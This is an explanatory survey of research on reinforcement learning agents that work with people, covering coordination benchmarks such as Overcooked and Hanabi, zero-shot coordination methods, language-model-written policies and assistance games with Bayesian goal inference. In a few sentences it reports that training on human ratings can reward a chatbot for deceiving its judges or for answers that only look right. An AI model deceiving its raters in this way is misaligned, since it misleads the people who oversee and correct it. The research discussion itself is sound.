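# Open research problems in human-AI collaborative reinforcement learning: trust, communication and shared goals

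## What does it mean for a person and a learning agent to work together?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to score higher next time. Human-AI collaborative reinforcement learning studies agents that share a task with a person. The agent may be a character in a cooperative video game or a robot that clears a table while someone else sets it. It may also be a language-model agent, which is a large language model that acts over many steps, usually with tools such as a search engine or a booking system.

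Trial and error works very well when the rules are fixed and a program can practise against copies of itself. Learning to work with people is harder because they differ from one another, make mistakes, leave things unsaid, and change their behaviour after seeing what the agent does. Most of the field's open problems come from this, and stating those problems properly takes a little mathematics.

### One cook, then two

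Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked that is now a widely used test in the field. Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Every player receives a reward of 20 for each soup served. At each step, a player can move in one of four directions, do nothing, or "interact", which has an effect that depends on what the player is facing.

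Suppose first that the agent cooks alone. The state is everything about the kitchen that matters for what happens next: where the agent stands, what it is holding, how many onions are in the pot. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed to its next action. The reward function scores outcomes, here 20 for a served soup and 0 for everything else. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards,

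E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a soup served at step 50 is worth about 12.1 and the same soup at step 100 about 7.3, so dawdling costs something. The E stands for an average over chance. States, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and discount together make up a Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the kitchen got there.

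Q-learning, a classic learning method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total discounted reward from taking action a in state s. After every step it moves the old estimate a little towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state s′. At first only serving has any value. Over many rounds the value spreads backwards to dishing up, filling the pot, and finally walking towards the onions. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, without a table of estimates, making an action more likely when it turned out better than average. Carroll and colleagues used a policy-gradient method.

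When a person joins the agent, the next state depends on both players' actions, and the model becomes a Markov game. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual two-player definition: a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that maps the state and both actions to the next state, and a reward function for each player. In the cooperative version, the two reward functions are the same. Each player has a policy, and both try to maximize the expected discounted sum of the shared reward.

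When an agent works with a person, it has no single best policy, only a best response to whatever the person does. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show why this causes more trouble in cooperation than in competition. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects a score of 3, but gets 7 when the person makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, the agent goes for the option worth 8, counting on the person to do their half, but the person makes a mistake and the pair gets 1, the lowest possible score. A partner's mistake lowers the score when the agent hasn't planned for it, which is a large part of why self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, carries over so poorly from Go to cooperative cooking games.

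A shared reward is also a weak measure of cooperation. In some kitchen layouts one cook can do the whole job, so a team can score well while its members ignore each other or while the person compensates for an agent that doesn't adapt. Biswas and colleagues counted how often one player's action set up something the other's action needed, such as when one left an onion on the counter and the other then used it. Agents with high scores and a reputation for cooperating produced few of these interactions. This may not matter much if the score is the only goal, but it matters a good deal if the next task requires both players to work together.

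### When the agent cannot see everything

In Overcooked, both players see the full state. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a kitchen where the robot doesn't know the most important fact, which meal the person wants. It is either a sandwich (two units of bread, one of meat) or tomato soup (one of bread, one of meat, two of tomatoes), and by assumption the person can't tell the robot directly. Both get a reward of 1 if they make the right meal and 0 otherwise.

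The model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which part of the state is hidden and the agent must infer it. It extends the ordinary decision process with a set of observations and a function that gives the probability of each observation in each state. Instead of the state itself, the agent keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to every state it might be in, and updates that belief as evidence arrives.

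In a made-up example, the robot starts out thinking the person is equally likely to want soup or a sandwich. It assumes that a person who wants soup reaches for tomatoes 80% of the time, and that a person who wants a sandwich does so 10% of the time, by mistake. When the person reaches for tomatoes, Bayes' rule raises the robot's belief in soup from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or about 89%. The robot then needs a plan that branches on what the person does. In an example from Malik and colleagues, the robot prepares meat first, since both recipes use it, then adds a second slice of bread if the person responds with bread, or more tomatoes if the person responds with tomatoes.

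The problem is a POMDP only as long as the person's choices depend on the recipe and the counter alone, which makes the person mathematically part of the environment, like a pot with a timer. Once the person starts to think about the robot, perhaps taking tomatoes first because that is the clearest hint, their actions depend on the robot's belief and the belief depends on their actions. The problem is then a game again. A common approach is to fix a human model, which predicts what the person will do, and find the best response to it. This turns the game back into a single-agent POMDP, but the solution is wrong wherever the human model is wrong.

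### Three ways to share the work

"Working with a person" covers at least three arrangements, and results from one often don't transfer to another.

In the simplest arrangement, the person gives feedback while the agent learns, but does none of the task themselves. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, list scores for behaviour, advice about particular actions, preferences between options, and demonstrations as forms of this input. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way of tuning chatbots, is an example. People judge responses, a reward model learns to predict their judgements, and the chatbot learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, argue that this training can reward a chatbot for deceiving the people who judge it, and that scoring single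 responses discourages an assistant from asking what the user meant.

Alternatively, the person and the agent both act and both know the goal, as in the onion kitchen. Neither has to explain the goal to the other, so the only difficulty is coordinating who does what and when.

In other cases, both act but only the person knows the goal, as with the sandwich and the soup. This is called an assistance game, in which the two share a reward function that the agent does not know at the start. Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant of this kind to help people build houses in the block-building game Minecraft. In one episode, the assistant built the walls too high. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant treated this move as information about the goal and removed the rest.

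Goals don't divide into known and unknown as cleanly as the definitions suggest. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an Overcooked kitchen with two orders, one for three onions and one for three tomatoes. Both players know the orders, but a person who dislikes onions may pick up only tomatoes, and a helpful agent should go along with that. Most real shared tasks probably also combine a known official goal with personal wishes unknown to the agent.

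### Where language-model agents fit

These arrangements apply to language models at different stages of training. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes preference training as a decision process with a single step, in which the model gives one response to one prompt and receives one score. Training a language-model agent is a POMDP with many steps. The agent's actions include text and tool calls, and its observations include search results, error messages and what the user writes. It may receive reward only when the task is done, or receive part of it along the way.

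So the person starts as a judge outside the task and becomes a participant who sends the agent messages. During training, another language model playing a customer often takes the person's place. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) treats simulated users, from cooperative customers to vague and emotional ones, as a distinct training method. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated users are almost always too good at stating every detail clearly. They trained a small model on simulated retail customer service, then blanked out each sentence of the user's replies with 40% probability, and success fell from 53.9% to 41.2%.

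Like the robot in the sandwich kitchen, a language-model agent has to find out what the user wants, such as a particular booking or refund. Yet the mathematics of its training still usually treats the user as part of the environment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, notes that several interacting agents call for a Markov game but leaves the formal treatment out of its scope. Treating the user as a full player might make better assistants, but this is largely untested at the scale of current language models.

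### Three unknowns

An agent that shares a task with a person faces three unknowns: what the person will do, what the person wants, and how far each should trust the other.

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) argues that agents do better to learn the causes of behaviour, including preferences and beliefs, than to learn only to predict it. The paper accepts that an agent that could predict every move would hardly need to ask about motives, but in practice there are far too many possible strategies to learn one by watching.

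However, inferring what people want from their behaviour requires a human model, and the inference is only as accurate as that model. In the tomato example, a person who tends to grab whatever is nearest might reach for the tomatoes 50% of the time when they want soup and 40% of the time when they want a sandwich. Seeing them do so would then raise the robot's belief that they want soup from 50% to 56%, instead of to 89%. A robot with the wrong human model can therefore be confident and wrong about what the person wants.

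Trust affects both communication and shared goals. A cook who doubts that a robot will fetch the plates fetches them herself. If the robot reads every action as a sign of preference, it may conclude that she likes fetching plates and leave the task to her, which gives her less reason to trust it next time. The robot must also decide how much weight to give her instructions and corrections, since any of them may be a mistake. Research tends to study trust, communication and goals one at a time, holding the other two fixed. This is a reasonable method, but a solution to one problem can fail when the assumptions about the other two are wrong.

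Four terms need fixing here, since the literature uses them loosely.

- **Trust** is a person's expectation that the agent will do its part.
- **Reliance** is the observable act of letting the agent proceed or accepting its output.
- **Calibrated trust** is trust that matches how reliable the agent is in the task at hand. An agent can deserve trust with onions and none with the oven.
- **Common ground** is what both partners know and know that the other knows. A dish left on the counter can mean "the soup is ready" only if each cook expects the other to read it that way.

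*Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as the willingness to accept and rely on an AI system's suggestions, which merges trust with reliance. The two are worth separating because they can differ. A cook in a hurry may let the robot serve without believing it will get the order right, and another may trust it completely and still prefer to do the plating. Researchers who record only who served the soup can't distinguish these cooks from those whose trust and reliance agree.

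### Where the field came from

Engineers were asking how to divide work between people and machines long before machines could learn. A ten-level scale of automation from that period ranks systems by how much of the decision the machine makes. Li, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Collaborative Reinforcement Learning*, trace this history through Hollnagel and Woods, who proposed cognitive systems engineering in 1983, and Schmidt, who in 1991 sorted cooperation into augmentative, integrative and debative levels. Roughly, these levels describe partners who add capacity, combine different skills, or test each other's judgement. In 2009 Johnson and colleagues proposed a design approach for joint activity, in which person and machine depend on each other's actions.

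Interactive reinforcement learning introduced a human teacher because agents learned too slowly on their own. Thomaz and Breazeal let people score an agent by moving a slider with the mouse. Knox and Stone's TAMER system learned from a trainer's mouse clicks. Human reaction time was an early difficulty. By the time a person clicked, a fast agent had already taken several more actions, and it could not tell which action the click was for. Knox and Stone handled this by estimating a probability distribution over the delay.

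The 2021 survey combined the two traditions under the name "collaborative reinforcement learning", drawing on 69 articles. *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Li, 2024) extended the survey to 134 articles. Most of that work is less collaborative than the name implies. Li, Shi and colleagues describe the aim as making reinforcement learning more efficient, so the person mainly helps the agent. They also held that reinforcement learning worked well only where the agent could observe the full state, a limit that the training of language-model agents has since overcome.

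Later surveys cover more kinds of human involvement. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has always had people in the loop, because people define the problem, guide the learning, judge whether the agent is ready and put it to use. Xiao and colleagues sort the methods into five families: learning from feedback, learning from demonstrations, sharing control, asking people questions, and explaining the agent's policy. Only shared control is defined by the person and the agent steering the same task together.

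By November 2026, the emphasis had shifted to the agent's obligations to the person. In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report from the multi-agent research community, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) name five challenges: understanding people, managing authority and commitments, handling disagreement, guarding against undue influence and deception, and learning in both directions. For trust, they aim for appropriate reliance rather than maximum acceptance. They also warn that guarantees proved for a formal model may fail when an agent misreads language, lacks information or uses a tool that behaves unexpectedly.

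## Can an agent work with a person it has never met?

Partners who both know the goal can still find it hard to work together if they have never met. An agent achieves zero-shot coordination when it cooperates well with a partner it never met in training. Much of the difficulty comes from conventions, which are arbitrary but shared ways of doing a task, such as passing on the left.

### Ten levers

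*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) uses a small game to explain the problem. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without talking. If they choose the same lever, they earn its reward, and otherwise they earn nothing. Nine levers have a reward of 1 and the tenth has a reward of 0.9.

In self-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself that always makes the same choice, so it learns to pull one of the nine levers worth 1 instead of the odd lever worth 0.9. Which of the nine it learns to pull is a matter of chance, so two agents trained separately match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 every time if both pulled the odd lever, the only one that the rules distinguish from the others.

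J(π₁, π₂) is the expected total reward when the first player follows policy π₁ and the second follows π₂. If training run A produces the pair A₁ and A₂, its self-play return is J(A₁, A₂). The cross-play return is the average of J over many pairs of players from different runs, such as J(A₁, B₂), in both seating orders. Agents that learned the lever game by self-play have a self-play return of 1 and a cross-play return of 0.11. For agents that choose the odd lever, both returns are 0.9.

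Cross-play is easy to measure because it needs no human participants. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, describe a high cross-play score between runs of one method as necessary but not sufficient. Agents that can't coordinate with agents from other runs of the same method are unlikely to coordinate with unfamiliar partners, but they can also coordinate perfectly with each other while playing in a way that no person would follow.

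People can also coordinate using shared associations, which the lever players lack. Two friends who lose each other in New York, for example, can both head for a famous landmark. Hu and colleagues deliberately leave out these associations, which simplifies the problem but makes it less like meeting a person.

### Collisions in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues built the Overcooked kitchen to test whether agents trained through self-play can also work with people. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five layouts and trained a model to imitate the players. They then trained an agent with this model as its partner and compared it with agents that had played only with other agents. Sixty people recruited online each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored higher in three layouts and about the same as the best rival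 in the other two.

The self-play agents failed mostly because their habits were rigid. In one ring-shaped layout, players can carry onions in either direction, but a self-play agent usually had one fixed direction for each part of the job. When it met someone coming the other way, it kept bumping into them until they gave way. In a layout with two pots, the agent used only one and waited for the person to serve from it while the person was filling the other.

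The gap between agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues suspected that people learned the agents' odd habits and worked around them, which the imitator could not do. They also suggested that self-play might do better if one agent were trained across many layouts, because it might then have to learn more general habits. Other researchers took up that idea several years later.

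### Shuffling the labels

Hu and colleagues' own remedy, Other-Play, starts from the symmetries of a task. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged. Swapping two of the levers that pay 1 is a symmetry, while swapping one of them with the 0.9 lever is not. Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest J(π₁, π₂). Other-Play maximises

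E[J(π₁, φ(π₂))],

where φ is a symmetry drawn at random and φ(π₂) is the partner's policy after the relabelling. The agent in effect trains with a partner that plays the same strategy under shuffled names. If both prefer one of the nine better levers, the shuffle makes them miss each other eight times in nine. The odd lever keeps its place under every shuffle, so training now favours it. In practice, the program gives each player its own random relabelling at the start of every game and leaves the rest to an ordinary self-play algorithm.

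The main test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They must play cards in the right order to complete five coloured stacks, for a maximum score of 25, and three mistakes end the game. A player can use one of a limited number of hints to point out all of a partner's cards of one colour or number. Self-play agents turn these hints into private codes. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make the partner play the leftmost card. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) notes that the game has 120 symmetries, one for each way of rearranging its five interchangeable colours.

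The self-play agents scored 23.97 with their usual partner and 2.52 with agents from other training runs. Other-Play raised the second score to 15.32 with almost no drop in the first. Adding a side task, predicting which cards are safe to play, raised the second score further, to 22.07.

Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play bot, they averaged 9.15 and lost all their lives in 85% of games. The sample is small, but the self-play result is a warning. That bot averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance events of a training run, and less than half of that with people.

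Other-Play needs someone to supply the symmetries. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, note that finding them is computationally hard. A real kitchen may also have few exact ones. Cui and colleagues trained a series of agents, each learning to play well with the one before it, and got competitive cross-play scores without using symmetries. Hu and colleagues had tried a similar method without success. Cui and colleagues' method differed in training all the agents at the same time.

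Shuffling also fails to remove some private codes. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that works equally well however the colours are rearranged. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) presents a two-round lever game in which players see each other's first choice. If those choices match, Other-Play treats both players repeating and both players switching as equally optimal, but a player who repeats will fail to match a partner who switches. Most people would presumably repeat, but the game's symmetries don't favour either plan.

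### Practising with many partners

An agent can also practise with partners who differ from one another. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. They first trained 32 self-play agents with different random seeds and kept three snapshots of each: untrained, halfway to its final score, and fully trained. They then froze all 96 and trained a new agent to play well with any of them. The partners vary in their conventions because of the seeds and in skill because of the snapshots.

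Including the early snapshots in training greatly improved the new agent's scores. When it played with a model that imitates people, the pair delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 without the snapshots. With a partner that acted at random, leaving out the snapshots lowered the average from 8.6 to 1.0. People stand still much of the time, which a fully trained self-play partner almost never does, so practice with weak partners probably prepares an agent for hesitation as well as mistakes.

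In a study with 114 people, teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent tested, including one trained with an imitator, as in Carroll and colleagues' study. An agent can therefore learn to work with people without any recordings of them. The Fictitious Co-Play agent also used both pots about equally, as people do, while the others used one pot much more often.

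How well a Fictitious Co-Play agent cooperates depends on the partners it trains with. These partners all learned to maximise the same official reward, so none has private preferences like those of the cook who dislikes onions. In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, a Fictitious Co-Play agent added onions to a tomato soup that such a cook had started, which made the soup worthless.

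Different random seeds may also produce too little variety. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, tested a task in which four agents on a small grid must each reach a different goal. There are 24 ways to assign agents to goals, and every team has to settle on one. Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 with familiar partners and 236 with agents from other runs. Kang and colleagues scored 957 with agents from other runs by penalising practice partners for entering certain states, chosen afresh during training. The partners therefore had to find other ways to do the task.

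Larger teams make it even harder to cover every possible partner. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that partner variety alone can produce an agent that is only tolerable with everyone. They also reward the agent for actions that make a teammate more likely to follow up usefully, and for steering the team towards patterns that scored well in training. In a study with 30 participants, where two people and one agent played Overcooked together, their agent did better than agents trained mainly for variety.

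### Practising in many places

An agent that has practised in only one kitchen can memorise its partners' routes. In 2025 Jha and colleagues trained one self-play agent across many computer-generated kitchens and found that it also worked better with new partners, much as Carroll and colleagues had guessed. The team also tried varying both partners and kitchens, but this did not perform well with standard models.

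Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) got the combination to work in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, has two training stages. In the first, several agents learn separately by self-play, each across many generated layouts, and the researchers save early, middle and late snapshots of each agent. In the second, a new agent trains with these frozen snapshots as partners, again across many layouts.

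During the second stage the new agent also learns to predict the kitchen's next state. One part of its network summarises everything the agent has observed so far, and another predicts the next state from that summary and the agent's action. Training maximises the expected reward minus a multiple of the prediction error. Since the next state depends partly on what the partner does, a summary that predicts well has to contain information about the partner. When the researchers removed the prediction task, cross-play scores dropped.

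They first tested the method on a foraging task, where two agents must reach one of two goals and stay there together. All the methods worked with familiar partners and goal locations. Plain self-play and Fictitious Co-Play failed once the goals moved. Jha and colleagues' method worked with new locations but did worse with new partners, and when both were new it scored about half as much as Cross-Environment Co-Play. So in this task, varying the locations did not stop self-play agents from forming private conventions.

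Seventy-three people played Overcooked in one of two standard kitchens. Each played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. Scores were highest with Cross-Environment Co-Play, even though most of the other agents had trained in those kitchens and it had not. It did not have a more varied set of practice partners, either. On the researchers' measure of how differently partners act in the same situation, its partners scored 0.30, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.43 for the most varied rival.

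A "new environment" here is a modest change, in which the pots, counters and onions move but the rules, actions and reward stay the same. The method also requires a simulator that can produce as many variations as training needs. That is easy for a video game, but for the household robots that Zhang and colleagues have in mind, someone would first have to simulate many different homes and the people in them.

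### Language models that write the policy

Chirra and colleagues (November 2026) trained no new neural network for most of their experiments. They gave a language model the rules of a game, a programming environment and two hours to write a policy as ordinary code. The model could have two copies of its program play together, see the score and revise the code. They told the model to write a program that would play well with independently written partners, but it could not test the program with any. The finished program then played without further help from the model.

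One of the benchmarks was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game in which players see only part of the kitchen and the recipe changes at random. Players gain 20 points for a correct soup and lose 20 for a wrong one, so a badly matched pair can finish below zero. In the "demo cook" layouts, one player has to infer the recipe from the ingredients the other puts in the pot. In the "grounded" layouts, a player can give up 5 points to press a button that reveals the recipe. The "test-time" layouts have no such button, and the partners have to agree on a signal while they play. The table gives average scores with partners from other runs of the same method.

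| Layout | Self-play | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 47 | 1 | 191 | 196 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 62 | 13 | 211 | 203 |
| Grounded, simple | −55 | 4 | 46 | 137 | 134 |
| Grounded, ring | −12 | −9 | 6 | 150 | 130 |
| Test-time, simple | −81 | −3 | 6 | 155 | 172 |
| Test-time, wide | −30 | −11 | 23 | 177 | 218 |

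The self-play agents played well with their own partners, scoring between 145 and 195. The best scores from older methods not in the table were 112 on the simple demo cook layout and 83 on the ring, well below the written policies' scores.

Results were similar in Yokai, a cooperative memory game in which players look at face-down cards and move them to group the colours. With nine cards and perfect memory, the cross-play scores were 4.8 for Other-Play, 7.3 for GPT-6 Astra and 7.0 for Claude Fable 5.1. In a version with imperfect memory, Other-Play scored at most 0.3, while the two language models scored 6.5 and 6.9. Pairs of people averaged 5.7 in that version, but over only 25 games, and none of them played with the programs.

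The models are unlikely to have relied on solutions memorised from their training data. When Chirra and colleagues asked about the six Overcooked V2 layouts, GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them. The Claude models named all six, but no model could draw one correctly. Programs written for two newly designed layouts also worked well together. Shared background knowledge is a more likely explanation, since all these models have learned from large amounts of human writing. It may play the same role as the famous landmark in New York, and if so it could also help models work with people.

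The instruction to work with strangers also mattered. When the researchers asked for the highest self-play score instead, the more capable models had a larger gap between their self-play and cross-play scores, evidently because greater ability also makes a model better at inventing private codes.

### Hanabi and written conventions

Results in Hanabi were more mixed. Experienced players often agree on conventions beforehand, and one online community, the H-group, has written a guide to its conventions. For example, a hint of "five" about the card due to be discarded next means that the partner should keep it. Chirra and colleagues tested policies with and without this guide, using two kinds of outside partner: bots trained on more than 147,000 human games, and a bot that a community developer programmed to follow the H-group conventions.

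| Method | Other runs of the same method | Bots trained on human games | Bot that follows H-group conventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 15.6 | 13.6 | 4.0 |
| Self-play with strong randomness | 24.4 | 11.6 | 4.4 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, rules only | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with the guide | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Hybrid, guided by GPT-6 Astra's code | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

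Off-belief learning, an older method, trains agents to interpret past actions as if they came from a fixed reference policy, which makes private codes less likely. It did slightly better than Claude Fable 5.1 with the bots trained on human games but much worse with the H-group bot. Written policies scored lower than the best neural networks when each played with its own kind, perhaps because code that tracks everything a long series of hints implies is hard to write.

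The guide helped a great deal when the partner followed it. With the bots trained on human games, it seems to have lowered Claude Fable 5.1's score a little, while GPT-6 Astra's rose slightly. An agent that assumes a convention its partner doesn't use will misread some hints, so it would be useful for the agent to find out first which conventions a person knows.

The hybrid in the last row is a neural network that learns by self-play, with an added penalty when its choices differ from those of a program written with the guide. It scored about as well as the best networks when paired with its own kind, and highest with both types of outside partner. A human partner would also have the advantage of being able to read the conventions the agent started from, although self-play may have added unwritten ones.

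### Can a bot stand in for a person?

Chirra and colleagues tested their programs with bots rather than live people, and they warn against taking the results as evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. Whether the results apply to human partners depends heavily on how well the bots represent them.

Testing agents with imitators seems to rank methods fairly well. In the Carroll, Strouse and Zhang studies, the agents that did best with imitators also did best with people. Such tests are less reliable for measuring how much methods differ, as the narrower gap in the first Overcooked study showed. Imitators can also play poorly. Strouse and colleagues built theirs from five recorded games per layout, and in two of the five layouts it performed worse than the imitator from Carroll and colleagues' study.

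The Hanabi bots were built from far more data, but they are strong players, averaging 23.8 out of 25 with each other. The board game club members who tested Other-Play knew the game but weren't experts. A program that does well with the bots could still confuse a casual player. Even if a bot closely matched the average player, we would learn little from it about the people it matched badly. The club's scores aren't directly comparable with the newer ones, because when a team ran out of lives, Hu and colleagues kept the points it had earned, while Chirra and colleagues scored the game as zero.

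### Agreeing on a convention during the task

People who have no convention often invent one as they interact. The two test-time layouts of Overcooked V2 require this, and the older methods scored close to zero or below on them. The written policies did much better because they can adapt during a game. Chirra and colleagues found code that signals an intended convention, detects when the partner departs from it, and then tries another. In these tests, though, both partners were programs whose authors had been told to prepare for unfamiliar partners.

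Neural networks can adapt during a game as well. The Cross-Environment Co-Play agent's summary contains a rough estimate of its partner's skill, and the agent acts differently depending on that estimate. In one situation, it put its onion in the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, relying on them to add the next one. With a weaker partner, it tended to use a fuller pot so that at least one soup would start cooking. Its estimates of human players' skill loosely matched the experience they reported having with the game, but Zhang and colleagues found little sign that the summary captured what a particular partner intended to do.

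*Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) divides the agent's policy into two levels. The upper level follows the partner's behaviour over time and selects one of several skills, and the lower level carries it out. An extra reward during training keeps the skills distinct, because they otherwise tend to become the same. The agent did better than the agents it was compared with, both with simulated partners and with real people.

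In training, however, each of its partners kept the same policy for a whole game, and the frozen partners in Fictitious Co-Play and Cross-Environment Co-Play don't learn either. Real people adapt while the agent is adapting to them. In the ring kitchen, a person and an agent who meet head-on might both turn round, meet again on the far side, and turn round again. Training with partners that don't adapt does little to prepare an agent for this.

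People's conventions may also be less tidy than those of trained agents. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 people played in the ring kitchen with an agent trained on several deliberately different conventions. The agent did better than an expert human partner. The researchers examined 5,000 moments from its games with people, and only 2,349 (47%) fitted a single convention with a probability above one half. In the rest, people may have been switching between conventions or using ones that the training had not produced.

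In most of these experiments, participants also played only one or a few games with each agent, often about a minute long, so the results cover first meetings. Someone who cooked with the same agent every day would develop habits around it, and a software update that changed the agent's conventions could suddenly make those habits useless.

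## How can an agent help when only the person knows the goal?

In an assistance game, only the person knows what counts as success, unlike in the games of the previous section, where both players knew. The agent has to work out the goal while it is helping. Researchers also call this cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour, and it is cooperative when that person knows the observer is there to help.

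### The formal game

An assistance game is a Markov game with hidden reward parameters θ, which represent the goal. In the sandwich kitchen, θ is the recipe. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that in a programming task, θ could be a set of tests that the finished code has to pass. Like any Markov game, an assistance game also has states, a set of actions for each of the two players, a transition function and a discount factor γ. The first state and θ are drawn from a known probability distribution.

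The person's policy πᴴ picks an action aᴴ from the current state s and θ. The agent's policy πᴬ can't use θ, so it picks an action aᴬ from the history, which is every state and every action by either player so far. Both receive the reward r(s, aᴴ, aᴬ; θ), and both want to maximise the joint expected return

J(πᴴ, πᴬ) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where the average runs over the possible goals as well as over chance events during the task. Nothing in J pays the agent for finding out θ. An agent that maximises J will still spend time finding out, by watching or asking, whenever the better help is worth the delay.

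As in the sandwich kitchen, a fixed πᴴ turns the game into a POMDP for the agent. The state is now the pair (s, θ), of which the agent sees only s, and θ stays the same throughout. At each step, the environment draws the person's action from πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ), and the agent observes that action and the next state. Its belief b(θ) changes by Bayes' rule:

new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) · πᴴ(aᴴ | s, θ).

The agent's own action doesn't appear in the update, because the agent chose it without knowing θ and so can learn nothing about θ from it.

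When an agent is trained on human ratings, an answer that only looks right gets the same reward as one that is right. In an assistance game, the reward depends on the goal θ, so a mistake lowers it by the same amount whether or not the person notices. If θ includes tests that the user can't see, a coding agent can increase its reward by looking for bugs the user would have missed. This works in training because the designers choose θ and can compute the true reward. Once in use, the agent has only its belief about θ, which depends on its model of the person.

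### Inferring a goal from an action

The most common human model is noisy rationality, also called Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that people usually choose better actions but sometimes slip, and that costly slips are rarer:

P(action | goal) ∝ exp(βQ(action, goal)).

Q is the total reward that someone with that goal can expect after taking the action. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and at very large β they almost always choose the best one.

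Suppose the robot considers soup and a sandwich equally likely, and the person can reach for either tomatoes or bread. Tomatoes are worth 1 more than bread to someone who wants soup, and 1 less to someone who wants a sandwich. With β = 2, a person who wants soup reaches for tomatoes with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 0.88, and a person who wants a sandwich does so with probability 0.12. If the person reaches for tomatoes, the probability the robot assigns to soup rises from 0.5 to 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. Each reach for tomatoes multiplies the odds of soup by e², or about 7.4, so a second reach raises the odds to about 55 to 1 and the probability to 0.98.

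If the person is more careless than the robot assumes, with a true β of 0.5, they pick the ingredient they need only 62% of the time. Two reaches for tomatoes should then raise the robot's belief in soup to 0.73, but it still rises to 0.98. The robot will be wrong in about a quarter of such cases, though it expects to be wrong in only one out of fifty. Watching for longer corrects this error, since even a careless cook picks the right ingredient more often than the wrong one.

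An unmodelled habit, like that of the cook who grabs whatever is nearest, can be worse. Suppose this cook wants a sandwich but reaches for tomatoes seven times out of ten, whatever the meal. After ten typical actions, tomatoes lead by seven to three, and the robot has in effect multiplied the odds of soup by e² four times. It now assigns soup a probability of 99.97%, even though the cook's actions contained no information about the meal. Watching for longer would make the robot more certain that the cook wants soup.

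### Learning goals and biases together

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that a robot can't separate a person's goal from their habits and mistakes by observing behaviour alone. The paper describes a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The robot sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For every policy and every R, some planner turns that R into that policy, so no behaviour rules out any goal. A cook who keeps taking tomatoes may want soup and choose well, or may want to avoid soup and choose as badly as possible. Watching the cook in more kitchens doesn't help, because both descriptions predict the same actions everywhere.

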